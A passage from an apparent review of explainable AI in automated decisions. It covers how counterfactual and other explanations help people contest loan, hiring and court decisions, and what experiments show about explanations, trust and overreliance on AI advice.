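It is harder to know that the two cases deserve the same decision. Any threshold separates some people who are nearly identical, and the invented lender should treat applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 differently. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a lender that rejects a 17-year-old and accepts an otherwise similar 18-year-old, who can legally sign the contract. Counterfactual methods will often find pairs like these because they search for the nearest case with a different outcome. An applicant needs some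 reason to think that the difference can't justify the outcome, such as learning that the model would have approved her for a larger loan.

**LIME and monotonicity.** Monotonicity here means that a feature should always push in the same direction. For the applicant at 0.60, LIME's formula would be 2 − 2x, which matches the model perfectly nearby. It falls as x rises, although the true chance of repayment goes up. The model's estimates must therefore be wrong nearby, and they are. At 0.55, for instance, the model gives 90% instead of 55%. But the lender approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, and it is right to. LIME has exposed wrong probabilities without a single wrong decision. (Swapping approvals and refusals throughout gives the same result for a refused applicant.)

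Even this much requires LIME's formula to fit the model well, or the wrong direction might be LIME's mistake. The condition is

E[(g − p̂)²] < Var(w·x)

where g is LIME's formula, p̂ is the model's estimate, w is the formula's weight for the feature, and LIME varies the features independently. The left side is the formula's average squared error near the applicant. The right side is how much the feature's own term varies there. If the model's estimate really rose with the feature, a formula with a falling term would have an error at least that large.

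**Anchors and sufficient reasons.** An anchor is a rule that almost always determines the model's decision for applicants similar to the one in question, whatever their other features. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a low current-account balance and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Ten of the 83 had high savings. Suppose people believe that applicants with high savings should be accepted even when they want such long loans. If that rule is correct, the tree was wrong about those ten.

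An anchor can have exceptions, which might account for all the cases that fit both rules. If the anchor holds for a share 1 − δ of the nearby cases that fit it, the cases that fit both rules prove that there is an error only if they make up more than δ of all nearby cases.

An applicant outside the overlap learns only that the model is wrong about somebody similar. An applicant in the overlap can show that her own refusal was wrong, because she meets a condition that is sufficient for approval, but she doesn't need the anchor to show it. The paper's counterexample avoids this situation by using an applicant at 0.55. The model approves everyone from just above 0.25 to just below 0.75, which conflicts with the correct rule that people below 0.5 should be refused, but that rule doesn't cover her. In practice, the main obstacle is that few such rules are truly sufficient. For example, large debts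 can outweigh a very high salary, which many people think is enough for a loan.

### Wrong facts on file

Freiesleben and colleagues think that other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal by the bank's own standards. The most convincing is evidence that a feature value was incorrect. If the bank trusts its model, and the model would have approved the applicant on her true figures, the refusal was epistemically wrong. The bank could reply that the model might be wrong to approve her on those figures, but then it would have little basis for relying on the model to refuse her.

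Explanations don't reliably reveal such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If a counterfactual tells her that she needed a ratio below a certain figure, she can work out that hers already is. If it mentions her savings instead, she learns nothing about the mistake. Showing her the record would be simpler, as with the 50 mistyped incomes.

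Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of altered applications, which they call what-if access. Aisha could then check whether the correct ratio would have got her the mortgage. They argue that the GDPR's preamble already tells organisations to correct inaccurate data, and that its right to an explanation may extend to what-if access. The second claim is less well supported, because when the CJEU suggested a counterfactual explanation for CK, it didn't say that she could choose the changes.

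### Equally good models that disagree

Developers could usually have trained many models that are about equally accurate overall, a collection known as the Rashomon set. These models can still disagree about a particular applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The difference may come from something as trivial as the random number used to start the training. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats other researchers' description of predictive multiplicity as a "crisis of justifiability", since a person refused a loan may reasonably object that an equally accurate model would have approved it.

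Suppose the bank could just as easily have ended up with any of 100 models, of which 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve her. If a refusal is correct, 40 of them are wrong about her, and if an approval is correct, 60 are. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

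This is a good reason to have someone look at her file, but it wouldn't be enough for a reversal.

The bound cannot exceed one half, so disagreement alone can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. The bound also describes the process by which the bank got its model. If the 60 models are right about her, the bank was right too, however many other models disagreed.

The reason for the disagreement matters too. If the models put her chance of repaying between 80% and 86%, they disagree about the loan only because the bank's 83% threshold falls within that range. At worst, lending to her would then cost the bank $200 on average, so it could afford to approve the loan despite the uncertainty. If the estimates range from 40% to 95%, the bank doesn't really know how risky she is and needs more information.

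An applicant can't train 100 models herself, so she depends on someone else's figures. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call the smaller of the two shares the conflict ratio and test ways to estimate it. They created a dataset in which half the cases were effectively coin tosses, so the ratio for those cases should have been 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, the models behaved too similarly and the estimate was far too low. They got much closer with just 200 models, each trained on a different random selection from the sample. A bank that wanted a reassuringly low figure could therefore get one by training every model on the same data.

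An applicant could also get an alarming figure by using a loose standard for which models count as equally good. In that experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models that were right only 68% of the time, and a bank could fairly object that these are worse than the best model, which was right 78% of the time.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act supports reporting such conflicts, because it asks developers to document accuracy "for specific persons". But that information goes to the authorities and to organisations that use the system, so a refused applicant wouldn't automatically see it. Developers also can't know in advance whom a bank will assess. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the bank a tool to calculate the ratio for each person. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the GDPR instead, and say that an explanation should arguably include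 how uncertain the decision was.

Serious disagreement between similarly accurate models may be less common than the theory allows. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build many models with different weights but similar accuracy. The models agreed about individuals much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case.

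For the remaining conflicts, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk any model assigns. This gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt but will miss at least as many future reoffenders as any single model in the set. Hospitals can instead combine several models and let them abstain. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that doing so with medical models reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. A doctor can then take over the cases on which the models abstain.

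### Facts the model never considered

A decision can be epistemically correct given the features the model uses and still be wrong once someone adds another fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. Evidence e overrules a decision if d(x) ≠ d(x, e). For example, if software flags a student's work for cheating, her handwritten notes and earlier drafts might be overruling evidence.

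An explanation can help here by showing a person which inference to rebut. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns from a counterfactual explanation that it wouldn't have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him, though he still needs to know enough medicine to see this.

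Freiesleben and colleagues defend the use of overruling evidence with the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that using more features does not increase the average number of normatively wrong decisions an ideal model makes. The proof works for a threshold of one half but not for every threshold.

Suppose 100 applicants each have an 84% chance of repaying, given what the bank knows. With its threshold of 83%, the bank approves them all and is wrong about 16. It then learns a new fact, which shows that 50 of them have a 98% chance and the other 50 have a 70% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, and approves the first, one of whom defaults. Its wrong decisions rise from 16 to 36, but its expected profit rises from $4,000 to $44,000 because a default costs it much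 more than a missed customer. More evidence improves decisions if the bank weights its mistakes by their cost, but it doesn't always reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

The bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital has to persuade a loan officer that this changes her chance of repaying by enough to matter. Applicants will also mention only the facts that help them, so the officer has to ask about the others. Freiesleben and colleagues point to the GDPR's right to express one's point of view as a legal basis for submitting such evidence. They think a bank has most reason to listen when its model performs poorly or is uncertain about the applicant.

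### Objecting to the standard itself

These arguments appeal only to the decision-maker's own standards. This is useful in a negotiation, since a bank can hardly object to its own lending policy. But suppose a school accuses students of cheating whenever it puts the probability above 60%. Among those just above that threshold, about four in ten are innocent. An innocent student with no drafts to show can't win by appealing to the school's standard, so she has to argue that the standard is unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such arguments, along with complaints about discrimination.

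A decision can be discriminatory even when the prediction behind it is accurate. If past injustice has left one group poorer, membership of that group may predict default, and a bank that used it could be estimating the risk accurately. Correcting the file or training more models won't help an applicant who objects to being judged by group membership.

A counterfactual explanation might show that a decision was wrong. Huang and Grote imagine that a company turns Kenji down for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is an extra year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to contest the decision because of the effect of his race, even though race wasn't the smallest change. He doesn't have to show that the model misjudged how well he would do the job, because his complaint is about what the decision depended on.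 An explanation can therefore be much better evidence that a decision was discriminatory than that it was inaccurate.

He has to get the right counterfactual, though. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check every combination. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote want applicants to be able to choose which counterfactuals they see, so that companies can't leave out the ones that would reveal discrimination. They would limit the number of requests, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information.

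Applicants may also need help deciding what to ask. One discrimination complaint concerned Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, and the personality tests that employers used to screen people for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have needed evidence that his illness had lowered the result and that it didn't affect his work. His previous job reports could have supplied some of this evidence. Huang and Grote suspect that he might not have realised his illness was relevant to the test. They propose giving people like him a case worker, who could have told him to ask about it.

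## When trust in a machine's decision is rational

Contesting a decision takes time and evidence, so an applicant who gets a plausible explanation may accept the decision. The loan officer can't investigate every file, so she also has to rely on the model's scores. Both trust the model to some degree, and an explanation can increase that trust without giving them a good reason for it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

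Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something that could fail. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a model's recommendation to refuse a loan. Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what people count on it to do. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish the three because each can exist without the others. In one study they cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but both kinds of advice changed their judgements by similar amounts. A loan officer may distrust a model and follow it anyway because her manager questions every override.

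Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine, since trust involves expecting goodwill and a program has none. They say people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, agrees that a machine can't respond to people's interests, but thinks they can trust the larger system of people, institutions and technology around it. This fits the loan case well, because the bank that uses the formula can betray an applicant's trust.

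### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust in terms of a "contract", which is anything specific that a person expects a model to do. One contract might be to predict repayment accurately, and another to treat racial groups equally. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that she is wrong. The concept of trust applies only when she has something at risk.

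A user's trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so she may get good results. But if somebody made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, she would trust the model just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model always works as she expects. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again.

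Trust can pass this test and still be too high, because a causal link doesn't justify any specific level of trust, as Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% and an officer's confidence in it drops from 99% to 95%, her trust responds to the model's quality but is far too high.

Knowing when a model is right can also matter more than its overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it is right for 90% of employees and 10% of self-employed people, and equal numbers of each apply. An officer who learns this from an explanation can follow the model for employees, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

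### When an explanation earns trust

Ferrario and Loi, two of the three philosophers who proposed design publicity, think of trust as relying on something without checking it much. They hold that explanations foster trust if and only if they support a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the person to monitor the system less. Jacovi and colleagues add that the person has to understand the model's true reasoning and be able to compare it with her own idea of good reasoning. Together, these requirements give an argument with four premises, each of which can fail:

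| Premise | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| **The explanation is true** | A black box uses ethnicity, but a separate explanation system cites age |
| **The person understands it** | A customer takes the shape of a curve as evidence of how important a feature is |
| **It bears on trustworthiness** | A model trained on random labels has SHAP explanations that look like a good model's |
| **Her belief changes because of it** | She is impressed by the length of the letter and the quality of the paper |

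A faithful explanation, one that matches what produced the output, is guaranteed only to be true. Applicants often find it hardest to judge whether the explanation bears on trustworthiness. Cheon discusses an objection from the philosopher Scott Robbins, who doubts that it helps a loan applicant to hear that her debt-to-income ratio was too high, because she can't tell whether that ratio is a good ground for refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant needs both the explanation and the background knowledge to assess it. Without that knowledge, she can still spot a false figure and have good grounds for distrust, but correct figures may give her little reason to trust the bank's rule.

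Low monitoring doesn't prove that the premises hold. Ferrario and Loi describe a trained doctor who rarely checks an AI system because she has studied its errors, and a naive enthusiast who rarely checks it because his colleagues like it. They behave the same way, but only the trained doctor's trust is justified.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations often meet their condition when a user decides whether to trust an AI system. A user who studies an explanation is monitoring the system, which by their definition is the opposite of trusting it. She might monitor it less later if the explanations keep looking sound, but Ferrario and Loi think accuracy tests are a better basis for that. Their argument is convincing for a system that reads scans, because doctors can often find out later who was ill. It is less convincing for loan refusals, where sound explanations may be some of the best evidence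 a bank has, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

They are more hopeful about a patient's trust in a doctor and an AI system working together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The system is more accurate than she is on average, so she hesitates to overrule it. Then she sees that the pixels that most influenced its prediction are far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgement. The patient can trust the pair more because the dermatologist doesn't trust the system completely. A loan applicant could trust a bank for the same reason, provided its officers catch the model's mistakes.

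### Trust where explanation runs out

Sometimes nobody can give the officer a useful explanation in the time she has. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people then need trust as a substitute for explanation. They model explanation as a search through a network of concepts. The explainer has to find a concept the listener already knows and build a path from it to the new idea. For example, an engineer who wants to explain a model made of many decision trees to a doctor might start with the mathematics. Starting with the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions would be better, but the engineer may not think of that before the meeting ends.

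Each attempt takes time, and each failure can make it seem less likely that the two have much in common. Suppose that at first they consider every possible number of shared concepts equally likely. Their first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success. If it fails, the next has a 1 in 3 chance, then 1 in 4, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth $60 to them and each attempt costs $10, they should give up after four failures, when another attempt would have a 1 in 6 chance and be worth no more than it costs. They may still share many concepts that they never found.

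An explainer who knows more has to search longer for a concept the listener shares. If they share 10 concepts, an explainer who knows 100 needs about 9 attempts on average to find one, and an explainer who knows 1,000 needs about 91. Truong and colleagues conclude that the knowledge that makes a system valuable also makes it harder to explain.

Their model assumes that both sides are honest, want the same thing and communicate perfectly. This strengthens the claim that explanation can fail, since real conditions are worse. But the model doesn't show that trust is the right response. When explanation fails, the listener has to accept the output on trust or reject it, and she needs other evidence to decide which. Truong and colleagues recommend verifiable track records, like those that lead people to trust calculators. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious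 explanations, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

Reliabilists rely on track records as evidence, but a track record can't show which of a bank's refusals are wrong. An explanation can help an applicant find a mistake in her file, even if it doesn't teach her how the model works.

### Following right and wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means following a system's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Overreliance is following incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers need cases with known answers to measure them.

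Suppose users decide 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and an AI system advises them. The system is right in 80 cases. Because there are only two answers, a user who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. Here are some invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow right advice (80 cases)** | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| **Follow wrong advice (20 cases)** | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
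| **Gap between the two rates** | 30 points | 5 points |
| **Correct decisions** | 74 | 78 |

The users have become much worse at telling right advice from wrong. They reject only 2 of the 20 errors, compared with 10 before. But if they also say that they trust the system more, a study that reports only trust and accuracy will count the explanations as a success.

Accuracy rose because the users followed the system more often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that as people follow an AI system more, their accuracy approaches the system's. Depending on which recommendations they reject, users who follow 94 of the 100 will get between 74 and 86 cases right, while users who follow 74 will get between 54 and 94 right.

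*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish between cases. A simple calculation does something similar here. Without explanations, users followed 74 recommendations, and following that many at random would get 64.4 cases right on average. With explanations, they followed 94, which at random would get 76.4 right. Following more often therefore adds 12 correct decisions. But users got 9.6 more cases right than random following would without explanations, and only 1.6 more with them, so they lose 8 of those 12.

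Both groups do worse than the system alone, which gets 80 right. To beat it, users would have to be right in more than half of the cases where they reject its advice. They are right in 10 of 26 such cases without explanations and in 2 of 6 with them. If the bank cares only about total accuracy, it should tell its officers to follow every recommendation, which would make the explanations unnecessary.

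There can be good reasons not to do this. For example, following wrong advice may do more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does more than one and a half times as much harm, the users without explanations do less damage overall, although they make more mistakes.

If these figures apply to refusals, the model's recommendation to refuse an applicant has an 80% chance of being right before an officer looks at it. The chance rises to 86% if an officer without explanations agrees, but only to 81% if an officer with explanations agrees, so the second officer's agreement gives the applicant almost no further reason to trust the decision.

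### How studies count overreliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress the difference between how people rely on AI and how good their decisions are. Judging both requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, as well as the accuracy of the AI system alone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several standards for excessive reliance, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong advice than for right advice. The users with explanations rely on the system excessively by the first standard, because they accept 94% of its advice and it is right 80% of the time. Their reliance is not excessive by the second, because they accept 90% of the wrong advice and 95% of the right advice.

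Even these separate rates can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Suppose the users answer each case alone before they see the advice. They are right in 56 of the 80 cases where the system is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. In the remaining 8 of those 20, they make the same mistake as the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. If the users always keep an answer that the system agrees with, that leaves 36 cases to examine:

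| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong at first, then switch to right advice (24 cases)** | 8 (33%) | 20 (83%) |
| **Right at first, then resist wrong advice (12 cases)** | 10 (83%) | 2 (17%) |

Researchers call the rate at which users switch to correct advice "relative AI reliance" and the rate at which they resist wrong advice "relative self-reliance." In this example, the explanations help users correct wrong answers but also lead them to abandon correct ones.

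Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to count overreliance. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice. Ten others counted only cases where the person and the system disagreed at first, and two studied how far the technology dominates people's decisions. Without explanations, the users in the example overrely 50% of the time on the traditional view, but only 17% of the time if researchers count only the right answers that users gave up.

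Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings can't replace the missing measures, because people may give high ratings to a system that merely agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. These participants may have had little to lose from a wrong answer, so the results are a doubtful guide to how a loan officer or doctor would behave.

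A bank could run a more relevant test on its own officers. It could take 100 old applications, change the income in 20 of them so that the model wrongly recommends refusal, and supply documents that show the correct figure. If officers who see explanations overturn no more of those 20 recommendations than officers who don't, the explanations aren't helping officers catch this kind of mistake.

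## What explanations do to people's trust and reliance in experiments

In many experiments, people make decisions with advice from an AI system, and researchers compare those who also get explanations with those who don't. On average, explanations slightly increase people's trust in the system but hardly improve their decisions. Individual results vary a lot, because an explanation that helps one person notice a mistake can persuade another to accept it.

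### The pooled evidence

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, conducted a meta-analysis of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in one place and weak in another. "Weak" fits better, because differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the differences in trust.

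A correlation can't show that the explanations caused the trust, since companies that explain their systems may also build better ones. It also can't show that the trust was warranted. Atf and Lewis counted trust based on full information together with trust that someone instils by presenting selected facts. In one study they describe, residents of a district in Vienna helped develop a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to them, and they trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it and not a company.

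In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles on whether explanations help people choose the right answer.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advice with explanations, against no help** | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone** | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

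The effects are in standard deviations. If people's scores on a task typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points over no help. Compared with advice alone, the gain would be only about 1 point.

Even that 1 point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises if, for example, the researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or leave many participants out of the analysis. The effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

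The kind of explanation didn't make a clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each feature counted, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues had earlier reached much the same result with less data in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for which they found only nine suitable articles. They estimated that explanations added 0.07 to the effect of AI advice, but couldn't rule out zero. They also estimated that the true effect in another study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new explanation might do considerable good or harm.

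Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations also led people to accept more wrong advice. Experiments can show this if they measure separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score.

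The charts for the low scores contained the mistake. In one, the applicant's final grade counted strongly against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV should have seen that something was wrong, so Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to help.

Participants noticed some of the errors. Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made no significant difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. They also made people feel they understood the algorithm better.

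Participants reported about the same trust in the algorithm with or without charts, so a study that measured only reported trust would have missed the harm. The result needs to be replicated, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and only about 40% of the participants had ever selected job applicants. The "accurate" scores were also only the average judgement of six psychology students.

Clinicians are vulnerable to bad advice too, according to two older experiments. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they saw wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations. Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients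 with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice changed their accuracy by these numbers of percentage points:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard system** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Systematically biased system** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations highlighted the parts of an X-ray that influenced the system. They may have protected clinicians slightly from the biased system, but the difference of about two points could be due to chance. Similar highlighting did make the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study better at overruling a system's mistakes. Radiologists specialize in reading X-rays, whereas Jabbour's participants were general hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Neither of the older experiments tested the long written rationales that language models can now give doctors.

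Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found signs that written explanations can be especially persuasive. They asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and made a final choice. The suggestions were right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation of how much each fact about the student had counted, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

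When the system disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer at these rates:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | 48% | 34% |
| **Text explanations, experience with AI** | 51% | 37% |
| **Text explanations, no experience with AI** | 77% | 73% |

People with no experience of AI were therefore almost as likely to follow a text explanation when it led to a mistake as when it corrected one. These are descriptive comparisons of small groups, so the exact rates are uncertain. The formats also differed in more than appearance, because the texts and bar charts came from a real model, while the highlighting came from an earlier round in which the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance.

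Many participants barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation didn't follow the instruction. The system had agreed with everybody's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read it closely. In general, participants spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own choice as on those that didn't. A loan officer may also spend less time on an explanation when the model agrees with her, which would make it least useful when both have made the same mistake.

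### Ranges instead of single values

Another kind of explanation, the interval counterfactual, did better in an experiment on house prices by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), reported in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. It gives a range of values that would have changed a prediction. An ordinary counterfactual might be that a model would have priced a house above €500,000 if the house had been 120 square metres. The interval version might give any size from 115 to 140 square metres.

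The 236 participants first estimated house prices with the model's prediction in front of them. Those who saw intervals made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. Feature importance scores and ordinary counterfactuals didn't significantly reduce errors, though ordinary counterfactuals only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other, so Röber and colleagues go too far in concluding that intervals are clearly superior.

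Participants later chose whether to let the model price a house or price it themselves. Those in the interval group chose the model more often than those who saw no explanation. This probably helped them, since people generally made larger errors when they priced houses themselves. But when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, the intervals no longer had a significant effect on this choice.

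Seeing the intervals didn't seem to help people understand how the model worked. In another part of the experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for new houses, and no group did significantly better than the others.

### Explanations and the evidence behind them

Someone who wants to check a claim can also skip the explanation and look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

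One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of how certain the model was. A third saw only a sentence that restated the verdict and the model's certainty. All three did fairly well at telling right verdicts from wrong ones:

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation of the verdict** | 76% | 39% | 57% |
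| **Explanation of the certainty** | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| **Restatement only** | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts could be due to chance, but the difference in how many opened all the evidence is too large to be. People who got explanations seem to have treated them as a partial substitute for the documents. This didn't noticeably harm their decisions, although the explanations always supported the model's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

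Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how people would have done with explanations alone. In early trials, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI's output, so they may not need much explanation when the evidence is short and easy to reach. Warren and colleagues then had to steer participants towards the AI by setting a five-minute limit and asking whether they would use its verdict, rather than whether the claim was true.

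Participants who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations (correlation 0.26) and less on the evidence (−0.29). These correlations were small but worrying, because people who trust a system too much most need to check it.

The evidence could also mislead people. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. A bank that shows an officer a payslip avoids this problem only if she can tell that it is genuine.

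### Handing over the decision

Sometimes people have to decide whether to let a system act before they know what it will do. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team without asking anyone, unless the team muted it. A wrong answer could cost points.

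The players had no explanation before the agent answered, so they had to judge it by its record. In one match, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team muted it immediately.

Gor and colleagues estimate that muting the agent gained points for eight of the nine teams. Those teams got 79% of the benefit they could have had with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, often after the agent had already lost points. A track record can be good evidence for trust, but somebody has to suffer the mistakes that reveal a bad one, and those mistakes are easier for a quiz team to bear than for applicants refused by a bank.

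On other questions, the team gave its own answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents before deciding. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Always picking the better agent's answer would have given 78%, so the teams did better with the agents' help than either agent did alone.

Explanations rarely decided the players' answers. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and attributed 55% of answers to agreement between the agents and 4% to an explanation. Players also tended to favour explanations that contained quotations or used words similar to the question's, although signs that an agent had understood the question were a better guide to whether its answer was right.

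### People who have to live with the decision

A loan officer can override a model, but the applicant can only accept the refusal or contest it. If she trusts the model more, she may give up a valid complaint.

In a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had used AI and ruled against them. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the research, one group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

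Explanations of how the AI worked and explanations of the recommendation both increased trust. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the first kind and 4.33 with the second.

The press release mentions no test of whether people reacted differently to right and wrong rulings, but the figures for appeals offer some evidence. Explaining how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and explaining the recommendation lowered it by 0.93. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on learning about one's own case, and a general explanation can't reveal a mistake in that case.

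The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. Respect is a good reason to explain a ruling, and people who lose a case may value it even if they can't change the outcome. But a court can treat people respectfully and still decide their cases incorrectly.

Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% in both groups, courts will handle 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, which saves time. But ten people who would have appealed against a wrong ruling will also give up. An explanation that helped people judge their own cases would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. Researchers could test whether an explanation does this by giving participants rulings with known mistakes.

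### Explanations with nothing in them

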